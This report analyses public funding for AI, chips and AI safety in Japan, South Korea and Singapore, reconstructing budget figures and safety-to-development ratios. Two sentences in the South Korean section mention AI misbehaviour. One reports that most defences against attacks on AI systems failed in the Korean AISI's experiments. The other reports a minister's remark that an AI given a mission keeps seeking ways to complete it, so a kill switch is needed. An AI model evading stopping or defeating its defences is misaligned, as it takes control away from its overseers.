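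To get around the problem, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials for one or two years each, partly to carry out the projects in the ¥8.8 billion package. Three would handle planning, contracts, personnel and other administration. The officials were to arrive between April and July 2026, so some would start with less than nine months left to spend the money. Borrowing staff helps with the workload, but officials who leave after a year or two take what they have learned with them, and contractors also keep their expertise after delivering a tool.

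METI passes the ¥1.39 billion to IPA as an operating grant, but unlike most such grants, this one ends with the project. A jump in IPA's operating grant in fiscal 2025 or 2026 would therefore not show that J-AISI had gained permanent funding.

Late appropriations did less harm to the chip programme because NEDO's funds could hold the money for years. J-AISI's money is not in a fund of that kind.

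There are arguments for funding J-AISI through supplementary budgets. It received supplementary money two years in a row, and the second sum was larger. Contractors can start sooner than new recruits, and a young institute might struggle to spend a large permanent grant well. Even so, the Cabinet Office has concluded that J-AISI needs a stable source of money, and the governing party has proposed permanent grants.

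### Safety money at the partner institutes

J-AISI's budget understates what Japan spends on AI safety because other institutes also do publicly funded safety research. J-AISI has partnership agreements with IPA and four research institutes: the National Institute of Informatics (NII), the communications institute NICT, AIST and RIKEN. NII, for example, created the data for making Japanese-language output safer that J-AISI gave to other countries under J-AISI's name. The amount missing from J-AISI's budget is hard to estimate because the Cabinet Office's summaries list spending by ministry and seldom name the institute that receives it.

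The education ministry's research on making generative models transparent and reliable is the clearest candidate for inclusion. It received ¥4.69 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. For fiscal 2026 the ministry asked for ¥2.79 billion and got about ¥0.8 billion, so this research depends on supplementary money much as J-AISI does. NII is the likely recipient, given its work on Japanese language models, though the budget summaries do not name it. It is reasonable to count most of this money as safety research, but some may pay for building models to study, which is also model development.

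The communications ministry has a separate item for data to support trustworthy AI and a platform for evaluating models. The layout of the Cabinet Office's summary suggests that it is worth ¥38.3 billion, more than four times the whole J-AISI package. NICT is a plausible recipient of the evaluation money, because J-AISI plans to try out new evaluation techniques with it. However, the item also covers data that companies can use to train models, and the Cabinet Office lists it under AI development. Without a split between the two, the ¥38.3 billion can be included in an upper limit but not in an estimate.

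The ¥8.8 billion already includes AIST's robot research, so adding that research separately would count it twice. The ¥1.5 billion for safety research in fiscal 2024 may also have gone partly to AIST, but the board named only METI. RIKEN has no identifiable safety item in these budgets. Its visible contribution is the staff it shares with J-AISI.

The budget's headings are a poor guide to safety spending. In fiscal 2024, the ¥380 million was one of seven projects under a ¥14.01 billion heading for the safety of generative AI. The largest, at ¥5.25 billion, was for Japanese medical language models, and others were for services for disaster victims (¥4.26 billion) and offshore fish farming (¥0.4 billion). Each included some work on reducing errors or other risks, but most of the money went to applications. The only funding mainly for safety was the ¥380 million, METI's ¥1.5 billion, and the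 communications ministry's ¥1.97 billion for technology that checks AI-generated text against reliable sources.

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget has the opposite problem, because the Cabinet Office counted a project that is largely about safety as AI development. The project gave METI ¥8.98 billion for ways of testing self-driving software in which a single AI model handles the whole task of driving, and it cost more than the entire J-AISI package. The Cabinet Office's heading for AI governance came to ¥24 billion that year, out of ¥438 billion for AI, and included help for South-East Asian countries with AI rules and technology, as well as work against online disinformation. Japan's safety spending in that budget was therefore ¥1.39 billion counting only J-AISI's own project, ¥8.8 billion counting the package that bears its name, or ¥24 billion counting the governance heading.

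## Budget records: South Korea's chip and AI computing programmes

South Korea's largest figures for chips and AI, like Japan's ¥10 trillion, cover several years and combine different kinds of funding. The best known are a 33 trillion won package for the chip industry and the 150 trillion won National Growth Fund, but much of both consists of loans and investments that the state expects to get back. The yearly budget contains smaller sums that the state actually spends. For 2027, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which runs most of the state's AI spending, has 9.4 trillion won (about $7.1 billion) for AI.

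### The chip packages of 2024 and 2025

The government announced a support package for chipmakers in May 2024 and enlarged it in April 2025. Press reports at the time put the original package at 26 trillion won and the enlarged one at 33 trillion. The second figure includes the first, so adding them would count the 26 trillion twice.

According to the same reports, low-interest loans made up about 17 trillion won of the original package and about 20 trillion of the enlarged one, roughly three fifths of each. The rest was mainly for research, training, investment in smaller suppliers, and infrastructure such as power lines to new plants. These approximate shares describe what ministers planned to offer, and companies may have borrowed less.

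If the state lent 20 trillion won at two percentage points below the market rate, it would give up 400 billion won a year in interest, a fiftieth of the amount lent, not counting any losses from defaults. If a state bank makes the loans, the cost may appear in the bank's accounts rather than in any ministry's budget.

Package totals can also leave out South Korea's investment tax credits for chipmakers, which may be large. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's two large memory makers, together invest about 70 trillion won a year, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). If all of that qualified, each percentage point of tax credit would cost the state 700 billion won a year.

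Ministry budgets give a firmer idea of direct spending on chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Industry Ministry budget jumps 42% for AI* reports that the industry ministry has 3.7 trillion won in 2027 for applying AI in industry and for projects in semiconductors, robots and data centres, up from 1.69 trillion in 2026. The ministry also has 1.5 trillion won for a new chip cluster in the south-west, according to 세계일보's *AI·성장동력 집중… ‘3대 메가’에 119%↑ 3.7조 [내년도 예산안 처리]*. The 3.7 trillion probably includes the cluster, because the ministry's separate budget for regional growth looks too small to cover it. If so, the cluster accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

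### The National Growth Fund

The National Growth Fund finances companies and infrastructure in industries that the government considers strategic. In August 2025 the cabinet planned a fund of "more than 100 trillion won" over five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Lee Administration's First Budget] Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI*. The government later raised the total to 150 trillion won.

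The fund's managers can buy shares in companies directly, invest in smaller funds that choose companies themselves, or finance infrastructure with a mix of equity and loans. ZDNet Korea reports that they approved about 6.6 trillion won between January and March 2026. At that pace they would approve about 132 trillion won in five years, so the 150 trillion won is a plausible target for approvals. Payment comes after approval, however, and a company may draw the money over several years.

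In March 2026 the fund invested 640 billion won directly in Rebellions, a South Korean start-up that designs neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips built to run AI models. The government hopes that they will replace some of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that South Korean companies buy from the American firm Nvidia. The investment made up nearly a tenth of the fund's approvals in the quarter. Its final cost to the state will depend on how much the shares are worth later.

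Chips dominated the fund's first round of large AI projects, which officials called "K-Nvidia". On 14 April 2026 the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, chose six fields for a second round, including "sovereign AI", an effort to build a domestic supply of everything from chips and data centres to AI models and the services that run on them. Officials did not give a total for sovereign AI when they announced the round, so the fund's eventual spending on AI models is unknown. The fund also has a 500 billion won sub-fund for AI and chip companies.

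### The yearly AI budget

Sources give two figures for the South Korean government's total AI budget in 2026. The cabinet proposed 10.1 trillion won on 29 August 2025. In May 2026 the head of the government's budget office, Cho Yong-beom, gave a figure of 9.9 trillion won, according to Money Today. He did not explain the difference. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed the 2026 budget between those dates, so the most likely explanation is that legislators trimmed the proposal. News reports were still using 10.1 trillion won in spring 2026. The 2 per cent gap hardly affects comparisons with other countries.

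The definition of an AI budget matters more. Of the 10.1 trillion won total, the government proposed 7.5 trillion for what it called the AI ecosystem, which includes computing power, research and training, up from 2.7 trillion in 2025. The other 2.6 trillion, up from 0.5 trillion, was for applying AI in industry, public services and daily life. This second part included 900 billion won for putting AI into 300 everyday products, such as mirrors that analyse skin and devices that analyse a newborn's cries. Even this yearly figure included some lending, since the plan for everyday products came with 200 billion won in loans.

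MSIT proposed 9.42 trillion won for AI in 2027. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* puts this at 57 per cent of the government's total AI budget, which implies about 16.5 trillion won across all ministries. That would be two thirds more than in 2026, but officials may not have counted the same things in both years, because ministries are attaching AI to more of their work. For example, the land ministry's budget for self-driving vehicles rises from 61.8 billion won to 832.5 billion.

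MSIT divides its own AI budget into four headings. *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, ZDNet Korea, 2026) gives the total and the first three headings for both years, and 유, the science reporter of the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, gives the fourth.

| MSIT heading | 2026 | 2027 (proposed) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models and technology | ₩2,614.6bn | ₩5,593.7bn | 114% |
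| AI services and use | ₩1,206.7bn | ₩1,861.1bn | 54% |
| Universities, training and public access | ₩974.4bn | ₩1,170.7bn | 20% |
| "Megaprojects" in data centres, physical AI and chips | ₩298.1bn | ₩795.6bn | 167% |
| Total | ₩5,093.8bn | ₩9,421.1bn | 85% |

Some of this funding supports industry only in a loose sense. The third heading includes 106.4 billion won for digital services in villages and money to raise the number of "AI-centred" universities from 18 to 67. Under the first heading, MSIT proposed 15.2 billion won for AI safety technology.

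MSIT has 795.6 billion won for the megaprojects, and the industry ministry's 3.7 trillion won covers projects under the same name. The government's 2027 research budget includes 5.8 trillion won for the megaprojects across all ministries. The 5.8 trillion probably includes part of the two ministries' sums, so the three figures should not be added together.

### Processors, data and domestic models

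The largest item in MSIT's AI budget is 3.85 trillion won to strengthen the country's AI computing resources, up from 2.08 trillion in 2026. According to 유, buying 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors is only part of this item, though many headlines gave the full amount as the processors' price.

Dividing 3.85 trillion won by 10,000 processors gives 385 million won per processor. The same calculation for 2026, when the government planned to buy 15,000 GPUs, gives 139 million won. Newer processors cost more, but other equipment and services could account for some of the difference, so 385 million won is best read as an upper limit on the price.

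MSIT wants to start developing a frontier model, one that can compete with the best in the world, before the 10,000 new Vera Rubin processors arrive. It plans to begin with 7,000 GPUs that the state already has and 8,000 that it will rent from private suppliers.

Computing takes up 41 per cent of MSIT's AI budget in both years. The ministry presents the 2027 plan as a move beyond infrastructure towards data, skilled people and services. Spending on all three grows, but so does the processor budget.

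The fastest growth is in data. MSIT proposed 800 billion won, up from 30 billion in 2026, for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is about 800 won, or 60 US cents, per thousand tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. At that price, the ministry is probably planning to pay for specially written or licensed material, since text copied from the web costs far less. It also set aside 25 billion won to train specialists in generative AI.

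Funding for processors and data supports two model programmes, which MSIT may merge. In the existing one, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, South Korean companies compete to build a general-purpose model. MSIT evaluates them in stages, drops some each time and concentrates GPUs and other resources on those that remain. Critics say this takes too long and spreads scarce GPUs across several companies at the start, when the leading foreign developers are moving fastest. But a contest lets the state see which team performs best before it commits most of the money.

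MSIT plans a third evaluation in early 2027 and will probably then link the project to the new programme for a frontier model. In September 2026, officials were still considering how to link them, so the 2027 budget gives the resources for the frontier model without settling which companies will build it.

The government is also paying for people to use domestic models. MSIT proposed 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a service that will offer the public a chatbot and AI agents built on South Korean models. On 28 August 2026 it chose three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to run the service. The budget includes renting about 2,000 Nvidia B200 processors, which an MSIT official said would be enough for about 10 million users a day. With that many users, the service would cost the state 25,000 won (about $19) a year per daily user.

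### What the National Assembly passed

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, reports that the AI budget of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) stayed at the 9.4 trillion won the government had proposed. The ministry's total budget rose by 81.5 billion won during the Assembly's review, to 29.73 trillion won.

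The final amounts for individual items are less clear. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports that MSIT will spend 4.6 trillion won on GPUs, data and skilled people. The proposed amounts for computing, data and generative AI specialists add up to 4.675 trillion won, which rounds to 4.7 trillion. Legislators may have made a small cut, or the ministry may have grouped the items differently. MSIT published only about two pages of explanation after the vote, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* (2026), and these do not give separate amounts for GPUs and data. The figures of 3.85 trillion and 800 billion won are therefore proposed amounts, though the final ones must be close.

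The minutes will not contain the reasons for all the changes either. Legislators cut 6.2 trillion won from the whole national budget and added 10.3 trillion. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that legislators had passed disputed items to an informal group that kept no minutes, and that the leaders of the two main parties had settled the rest in private, according to 조 (2026), *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*.

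Much of MSIT's proposed 2027 budget comes from the new Future Fund, which the government created to hold the extra tax revenue from the boom in chip sales. It is separate from the National Growth Fund. The proposal draws 8.3 trillion won from the Future Fund, while the ministry's total budget grows by only 5.8 trillion, according to a breakdown of the ministry's accounts by 이, a reporter for the news agency Newspim. The Future Fund therefore pays for all of the growth in MSIT's budget and replaces some of its ordinary funding. The increase is easy to afford while chip profits are high, but if they fall, MSIT may have to cut programmes or compete with other ministries for general tax revenue.

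The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt. In the final agreement, the parties kept the Future Fund but reduced its planned 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. MSIT's AI total did not change, so either most of the cut fell on other programmes or the Assembly found other money for MSIT.

The parties also lowered the limit on how much of the fund's spending the government can change without a new vote, from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Because the government can still make changes within that limit, the accounts of actual spending, which it will publish after the end of 2027, will be better evidence than the budget.

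### The concentration in chips and hardware

In April 2026 the National Assembly Futures Institute, a parliament-funded research body, published a report on AI investment that divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, hardware infrastructure, foundation models, and applications. According to ZDNet Korea, the institute found that most of the government's investment went to chips and hardware. It argued that foundation models and applications bring the highest profits and the most market power, and that the state was investing too little in them.

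MSIT's budget for 2026 supports the finding, since two fifths of its AI money went to computing. But the result depends on whether one classifies GPUs as hardware or, as MSIT does, groups them with the domestic models they are bought to train. Under MSIT's method, 59 per cent of its proposed AI budget for 2027 goes to leading models and technology. The institute's method would count most of the same money as hardware. The 800 billion won for data is a shift towards models under either method, and MSIT proposed it after the institute's report appeared.

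Critics of the 2026 budget objected that the state's AI money was going to foreign GPU makers and to the few domestic companies large enough to run big projects. South Korean companies have about 80 per cent of the world market for high-bandwidth memory, but most of the GPUs that the state buys come from Nvidia. Supporters reply that training a frontier model requires this much computing power, and that no South Korean company could afford it alone. Buying GPUs now may make sense even if the government wants to replace them with domestic NPUs, which will take time to catch up.

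The institute doubted that South Korea could catch up with the leaders in large language models. It recommended more investment in physical AI, where no company yet dominates and the country's factories could be an advantage. Japan's officials made the same argument for their own robot programme, so the two governments may compete in the same field. The institute also suggested changing the rules for public investment funds, including the national pension fund, to let them become lead investors in AI start-ups. That would increase state-backed investment without adding to the yearly budget, and make the public cost even harder to measure.

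It also criticised the government for judging AI programmes by what it buys, such as the number of GPUs or the floor area of data centres. It warned of a repeat of an earlier programme for automated factories, in which companies installed equipment and then used it less than officials had expected. It found duplication among the ministries that share the AI budget.

MSIT's plans for 2027 still rely heavily on such counts, including 10,000 processors, a trillion tokens and 67 universities. After the Assembly's vote, Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI company 42Maru, proposed that the government instead count the companies that grew because of AI and measure the economic value they produced. His company would benefit from such a policy, but the proposal would at least let legislators check what the money had achieved.

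## Budget records: South Korea's spending on AI safety

MSIT planned to spend 224 times as much on AI models, computing and data in 2027 as on AI safety. Lee Ju-hee, a legislator from the governing Democratic Party, published this comparison on 6 October 2026, using data she had obtained from the ministry. Both amounts are annual budget money from one ministry, so the ratio doesn't mix in loans and multi-year totals, which distort many such comparisons. However, the ratio depends heavily on which programmes count as safety.

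### The 224 to 1 count

Lee's figures give an AI budget of 9,430.8 billion won (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Of this, 6,149 billion won (65.2 per cent) is for "performance and infrastructure", meaning model development, computing and data. Another 27.4 billion won (0.3 per cent, about $21 million) is for "safety and trust", which covers safety testing, red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), work against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments. MSIT's programmes for AI services, universities and public access probably make up most of the remaining 3,254 billion won.

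The AI safety budget is only slightly more than the 25 billion won that MSIT set aside to train specialists in generative AI. The ministry's purchase of computing resources alone is worth 140 times as much.

Lee counted no safety and trust spending at all in 2023. For 2024 she calculated a ratio of 36 to 1, so the gap grew more than sixfold in three years. She also calculated that performance spending would rise by 116 per cent in 2027 and safety spending by 36 per cent, which is enough to work out the ratio for 2026:

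- Performance spending in 2026: 6,149 ÷ 2.16 ≈ 2,847 billion won.
- Safety spending in 2026: 27.4 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 20.15 billion won.
- Ratio in 2026: 2,847 ÷ 20.15 ≈ 141 to 1.

Rounding in the two growth rates could move the result by about one in either direction.

The ratio roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2026, then rose by about 60 per cent in 2027, so most of the increase came before the budget that Lee was criticising. The government tripled its total AI budget in 2026, from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister at MSIT, said in January that the 2026 money would mainly go to infrastructure (5.4 trillion won), applying AI in factories and public services (2.4 trillion) and training people (1.4 trillion), according to 지디넷코리아's *류제명 차관 "국가 AI 기술력, G3 수준으로 끌어올려야* (2026).

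Safety spending also grew, by about 7 billion won in 2027. If performance spending had stayed at its 2026 level, the ratio would have fallen to 104 to 1. MSIT would have needed 43.5 billion won for safety to hold the ratio at 141 to 1, and about 171 billion to return to the 2024 ratio. The extra 143 billion or so would have been less than 4 per cent of the 2027 computing item. But it isn't obvious that the ratio should stay constant. The cost of testing depends on how many models and risks the testers examine, and it doesn't double when a developer trains a model on processors that cost twice as much.

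### Who sorted the items

None of the four headings in MSIT's AI budget is for safety, so someone had to pick the safety items out of several programmes. It is unclear whether the ministry or Lee's office did this. The difference matters because officials might label borderline projects as safety to make the total look better, while a legislator who wants more safety money has a reason to define safety narrowly. An itemised list would settle the question.

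The performance category is easier to check. MSIT's published headings for leading models and for the megaprojects together rise from 2,913 billion won in 2026 to 6,389 billion in 2027, an increase of 119 per cent. Lee's category is slightly smaller in both years and grows by 116 per cent. It looks like the same two headings with some programmes taken out, so this part of the count is probably sound.

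The safety category is harder to verify because it is small. MSIT's 15.2 billion won for AI safety technology would be 55 per cent of Lee's 27.4 billion if her total includes all of it. The other 12.2 billion would then cover deepfakes, ethics and similar work.

The zero for 2023 may only mean that no programme carried a safety label that year. Researchers can study the reliability of AI under other headings, so spending can appear to start from zero when a new label is introduced.

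Lee's total of 9.43 trillion won is only the AI part of MSIT's budget, although 박 calls it the ministry's budget. MSIT proposed 29.65 trillion won in total, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*. Safety spending is 0.3 per cent of the AI budget and 0.09 per cent of the whole proposal.

Her total is also 9.7 billion won higher than the AI budget that MSIT published. The difference is small relative to the total, but it equals more than a third of the safety money. It may exist because she included a project from outside the AI headings. 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that MSIT funds technology against deepfake crime under its separate heading for regional growth.

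### If cybersecurity counted as safety

Counting cybersecurity as safety spending changes the ratio most, though 박 does not list it among the safety and trust items. MSIT plans to spend 169.1 billion won on cybersecurity research in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry seeks nearly $2.2 bil. in ICT research budget next year* (2026). The ministry classifies this as "sovereign AI" research, and it makes up 39 per cent of the money in that category. Adding it to Lee's safety total gives 196.5 billion won and a ratio of 31 to 1. If her performance category already includes this money, moving it from there to safety gives 30 to 1.

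Some of the cybersecurity research could reasonably count as AI safety spending. AI systems can now carry out hacking attacks, and MSIT is funding technology that detects such attacks and responds automatically. MSIT also plans security models, which are AI systems that need testing. But much cybersecurity work protects networks from any intruder, whether or not AI is involved. AI safety testing checks what a particular model could do and whether its safeguards hold, while a programme to protect company servers may never examine a model. If a quarter of the research qualified, the ratio would be 88 to 1.

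Lee Hoon-ki, another Democratic Party legislator, found that MSIT's 2026 budget for responding to hacking equalled 1.6 per cent of its AI budget, according to 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*. That is about 81 billion won. Adding it to the 20.15 billion won for safety would lower the 2026 ratio from 141:1 to 28:1. This is close to the 2027 ratio of 31:1, but it is not evidence of a stable trend, because Lee's figure covers the response to hacking and the 2027 figure covers research.

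| What counts (2027 proposal) | Performance or industry | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Ju-hee's count | ₩6,149.0bn | ₩27.4bn | 224 to 1 |
| Only MSIT's item for AI safety technology as safety | ₩6,149.0bn | ₩15.2bn | 405 to 1 |
| All cybersecurity research as safety | ₩6,149.0bn | ₩196.5bn | 31 to 1 |
| Industry ministry's AI and megaproject money added | ₩9,858.0bn | ₩27.4bn | 360 to 1 |

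### Other ministries and chip support

Lee's count covers only MSIT, so it leaves out most of the state's support for chips. Adding the industry ministry's 3,709 billion won for AI and the megaprojects raises the ratio to 360 to 1.

A new 2.6 trillion won special account for the chip industry also starts full operation in 2027, according to 세계일보's *산업부 2027년 예산 13.4조…반도체·자원안보 투자 확대* (2026). MSIT draws 466 billion won from it, so adding the whole account to the ministries' budgets would count some money twice.

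The interior ministry plans to spend another 1,470 billion won on AI in government (강, 2026, *행안부, 내년 AI 민주정부에 1.47조 투입…클라우드 전환도 확대*). This programme includes cloud services and more reliable public computer systems, so only part of it is strictly AI spending.

In his budget speech on 2 November, President Lee Jae-myung gave a still larger total of 21.3 trillion won across the government for AI and the megaprojects, nearly double the 2026 amount, according to United Daily News' *AI預算近翻倍！李在明推南韓史上最大預算案* (2026). Dividing it by 27.4 billion won gives a ratio of 777 to 1, but this compares the whole government's AI spending with one ministry's safety spending. The 360 to 1 ratio has the same flaw to a lesser degree. Other ministries may also fund safety work. Until someone counts that spending, Lee Ju-hee's narrower ratio is the better measure because both of its figures cover the same ministry.

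### The Korean AISI's own budget

MSIT's budget has no separate heading for the Korean AISI. The institute is part of ETRI, the state electronics research institute, and is probably funded from more than one source. The budget records therefore give limits on its funding rather than an exact amount.

| Year | Most the institute could get from MSIT's safety and trust money | Comment |
|---|---|---|
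| 2024 | Under ₩20.15bn, if this spending rose every year | The institute opened in November |
| 2025 | Under ₩20.15bn, on the same assumption | First full year |
| 2026 | About ₩20.15bn | Worked out from Lee's growth rate |
| 2027 | ₩27.4bn | Government proposal |

The limits for 2024 and 2025 are loose. The Assembly normally passes each year's budget the December before, so it would have passed the 2024 budget months before the government hosted the AI Seoul Summit. Probably either ETRI paid for the institute's first weeks from its own funds or MSIT moved money during the year.

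The institute must receive only part of the 27.4 billion won, because the category also covers deepfakes and ethics. If all its project money comes from the 15.2 billion won for AI safety technology, its share is at most 55 per cent. A rough minimum is 3 per cent, because the institute had six technical evaluators in September 2026, who would cost 0.9 billion won a year at an assumed 150 million won each. Other staff, computing and contracts would add to that. A range of 3 to 55 per cent is too wide to support any claim about how much of the country's AI safety spending reaches the institute.

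이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) reports that a comparison published in September found the institute's budget and computing resources far smaller than those of its British, American and Japanese counterparts. The gap with Japan depends on which Japanese figure one uses. J-AISI's first project was worth roughly 3 billion won at recent exchange rates, its 2025 project about 12 billion, and the whole package that bears its name about 75 billion. That package is nearly three times MSIT's entire safety and trust budget, so the Korean institute would fall well short of it even if it received that whole budget.

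South Korea is changing how it pays its research institutes, which could make the figures harder to interpret. ETRI and the other state institutes have long paid part of their salaries from research projects they win, and the government is replacing this money with recurring grants. According to 이, grants will cover 70.2 per cent of salaries in 2027, up from 60.3 per cent in 2026, and all of them by 2030. SBS reports that this raises total funding for the state institutes from 2.6 trillion won to 3.2 trillion. MSIT records the funding under advanced technology rather than AI.

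If the Korean AISI's salaries move into ETRI's grant, MSIT's recorded safety budget could shrink even though the same people are doing the same work. The change could also help the institute. Recurring money for salaries, which J-AISI lacks, would let the Korean institute offer longer contracts, provided that ETRI gives it the posts.

### The minister's reply

Lee Ju-hee raised her figures with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, at the Assembly's audit of MSIT on 6 October, and asked whether the ministry was only pressing the accelerator on AI. The ministry promised to publish a safety plan in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

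In a social media post on 16 September, the minister, Bae, had already argued that South Korea could not risk slowing down, and that it should press the accelerator on research and use while fitting brakes that work. He was responding to calls from the heads of American AI companies to slow the development of the most advanced models. He wrote that a leading country that slows down is in a different position from one that is still catching up. 아이뉴스24's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026) reports that he then listed the government's next tasks as preparations for carrying out the country's AI law, the domestic model project, the public chatbot service, the security model and the frontier model. The legal work is the closest to a brake, and it needs far less money than the models.

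Another Democratic Party legislator, Kim Woo-young, pressed Bae on the same subject at the October hearing. Kim cited the Korean AISI's own experiments, in which most defences against attacks on AI systems had failed, and argued that control over AI mattered more than alignment (training a system to want what people want). Bae called a recent warning by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, self-contradictory because Anthropic had scanned used books from around the world to train its models. He wanted good guidelines for safe use alongside faster development, according to 이 (2026), in *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. But he agreed that people need a way to stop an AI system, such as a kill switch, because a system given a mission keeps looking for ways to complete it.

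Guidelines cost little to produce, so Bae's position is consistent with a small safety budget. Building a kill switch that works on a capable system is harder and would require funding for research and testing.

At the closing audit on 23 October, Bae defended the performance budget on security grounds. He told legislators that the government had started its frontier model project in April because of Mythos, an Anthropic model to which South Korea had no access, and that a frontier model would make defence possible as well as attack. On this view, part of the 6,149 billion won is also spending on safety. The argument has some force for cyber defence, but a domestic model strong enough to defend networks could also help an attacker. It would still need testing, so building one gives the Korean AISI more work.

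Lee Ju-hee complained at the same session that the government's response to a series of hacks was scattered and slow. Bae promised closer cooperation between ministries and told another legislator that he would soon announce a government-wide plan (이, 2026, *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*). That plan concerns cybersecurity and may be separate from the AI safety plan due in December.

### The Assembly's vote and the December plan

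The published results of the Assembly's 2 December vote do not show whether legislators changed the safety budget. MSIT's AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won, but the ministry's published figure was 9,421.1 billion, and doubling or removing the 27.4 billion won for safety would still have left a total that rounds to 9.4 trillion.

The Assembly had room to add money. It raised total government spending above the cabinet's proposal for the first time in five years (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The 81.5 billion won it added to MSIT's budget was about three times the amount for AI safety. None of the increases the ministry announced was for safety.

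Reactions to the vote also suggest little pressure from industry. The next day, 김 quoted five company, industry and university figures, most of whom wanted the state to buy domestic AI, support software firms or share its processors more widely. One, Ko Byung-chul of Keimyung University, mentioned liability for AI errors and algorithmic transparency as problems for companies that adopt AI. The article was about industrial policy, which partly explains the choice of people and topics.

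The safety plan can do only so much in 2027, because MSIT promised it for a month when the Assembly had already fixed that year's budget. To pay for new measures, the ministry could move money between its programmes, use the government's limited freedom to change spending from the Future Fund, or wait for a supplementary budget, as it had in 2026. Otherwise, new measures would have to wait for the regular 2028 budget.

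## Budget records: Singapore's AI, chip and safety spending

In 2022 Singapore gave the Digital Trust Centre, which now serves as its AI safety institute, S$50 million for five years, or S$10 million (about US$7.8 million) a year. The state's main AI programmes and its chip research total roughly S$560 million a year, 56 times as much. This gap looks far smaller than South Korea's, but the safety figure also includes privacy and identity technology, and the industry figure omits tax credits and other government incentives for chipmakers.

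### National AI Strategy 2.0

In December 2023 Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the National AI Strategy 2.0, which updated a 2019 plan. It aimed to make Singapore a leader in AI and use the technology for the public good. Wong announced most of the funding in his Budget speech of 16 February 2024, promising more than S$1 billion over five years for computing power, talent and industry development, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Pursuing Better Growth And Jobs*. The money was meant partly to secure a supply of advanced AI chips and partly to persuade leading companies to open AI centres in Singapore.

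Two weeks later the digital ministry, now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced its first measures under the strategy. They included up to S$500 million for high-performance computing, more than S$20 million over three years for scholarships and internships, and S$7 million for a fast-track master's degree, according to MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore’s economic potential* (2024). Under "trusted environment", the heading closest to AI safety, it announced guidelines on personal data in AI systems but no new money. It justified safeguards as a way to get more companies to adopt AI, much as METI did in Japan.

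The S$500 million is part of the S$1 billion, according to the technology news site Techgoondu (2024), which said the government might buy processors, rent them from cloud companies or make supply deals with chipmakers. Because the commitment is for "up to" S$500 million, the state could spend much less if companies invest more of their own money.

In the 2025 Budget, Wong set aside up to S$150 million for the Enterprise Compute Initiative, which helps companies use AI tailored to their business (Mothership, *Budget 2025*, 2025). It is unclear whether this comes out of the S$1 billion. The National Research Foundation, the state's main research funder, also granted the National Supercomputing Centre S$270 million (NSCC Singapore, *New S$270 Million Grant to Boost National Supercomputing Infrastructure*, 2024). The grant covers three years and follows S$200 million in 2019 (Chia, 2024). The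 money comes from a different funder, so it is probably separate from the strategy's. It also pays for a supercomputer used for many kinds of research, so only part of it is AI spending.

The four announcements total S$1.92 billion, or S$1.42 billion if the S$500 million is counted only once. If the two later sums also came out of the S$1 billion originally promised, the total would be no more than S$1 billion.

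### The AI research plan

On 24 January 2026, the government announced a second S$1 billion, this time for public research. The National AI Research and Development Plan provides more than S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030 for fundamental research, applied research and talent, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The first round was more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, so yearly funding roughly doubles.

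The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) also mentions more than S$500 million for AI Singapore, a national research programme, and S$70 million for SEA-LION, a language model for South-East Asian languages. The AI Singapore sum is probably the same money as the earlier round. The SEA-LION sum is the clearest price for a home-grown model in Singapore, and is about a fiftieth of what South Korea's science ministry plans to spend on computing in 2027.

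Most of this money comes from the state's five-year research budget. The current budget provides S$37 billion for fiscal 2026 to 2030, about 1 per cent of GDP, up from S$28 billion in the previous one. The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan* divides S$31 billion among research fields and purposes and keeps S$6 billion in reserve. Like Japan's framework, the budget is a promise that the government will turn into commitments year by year, and the council notes that the total may change.

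| Part of the 2026–2030 research budget | Amount |
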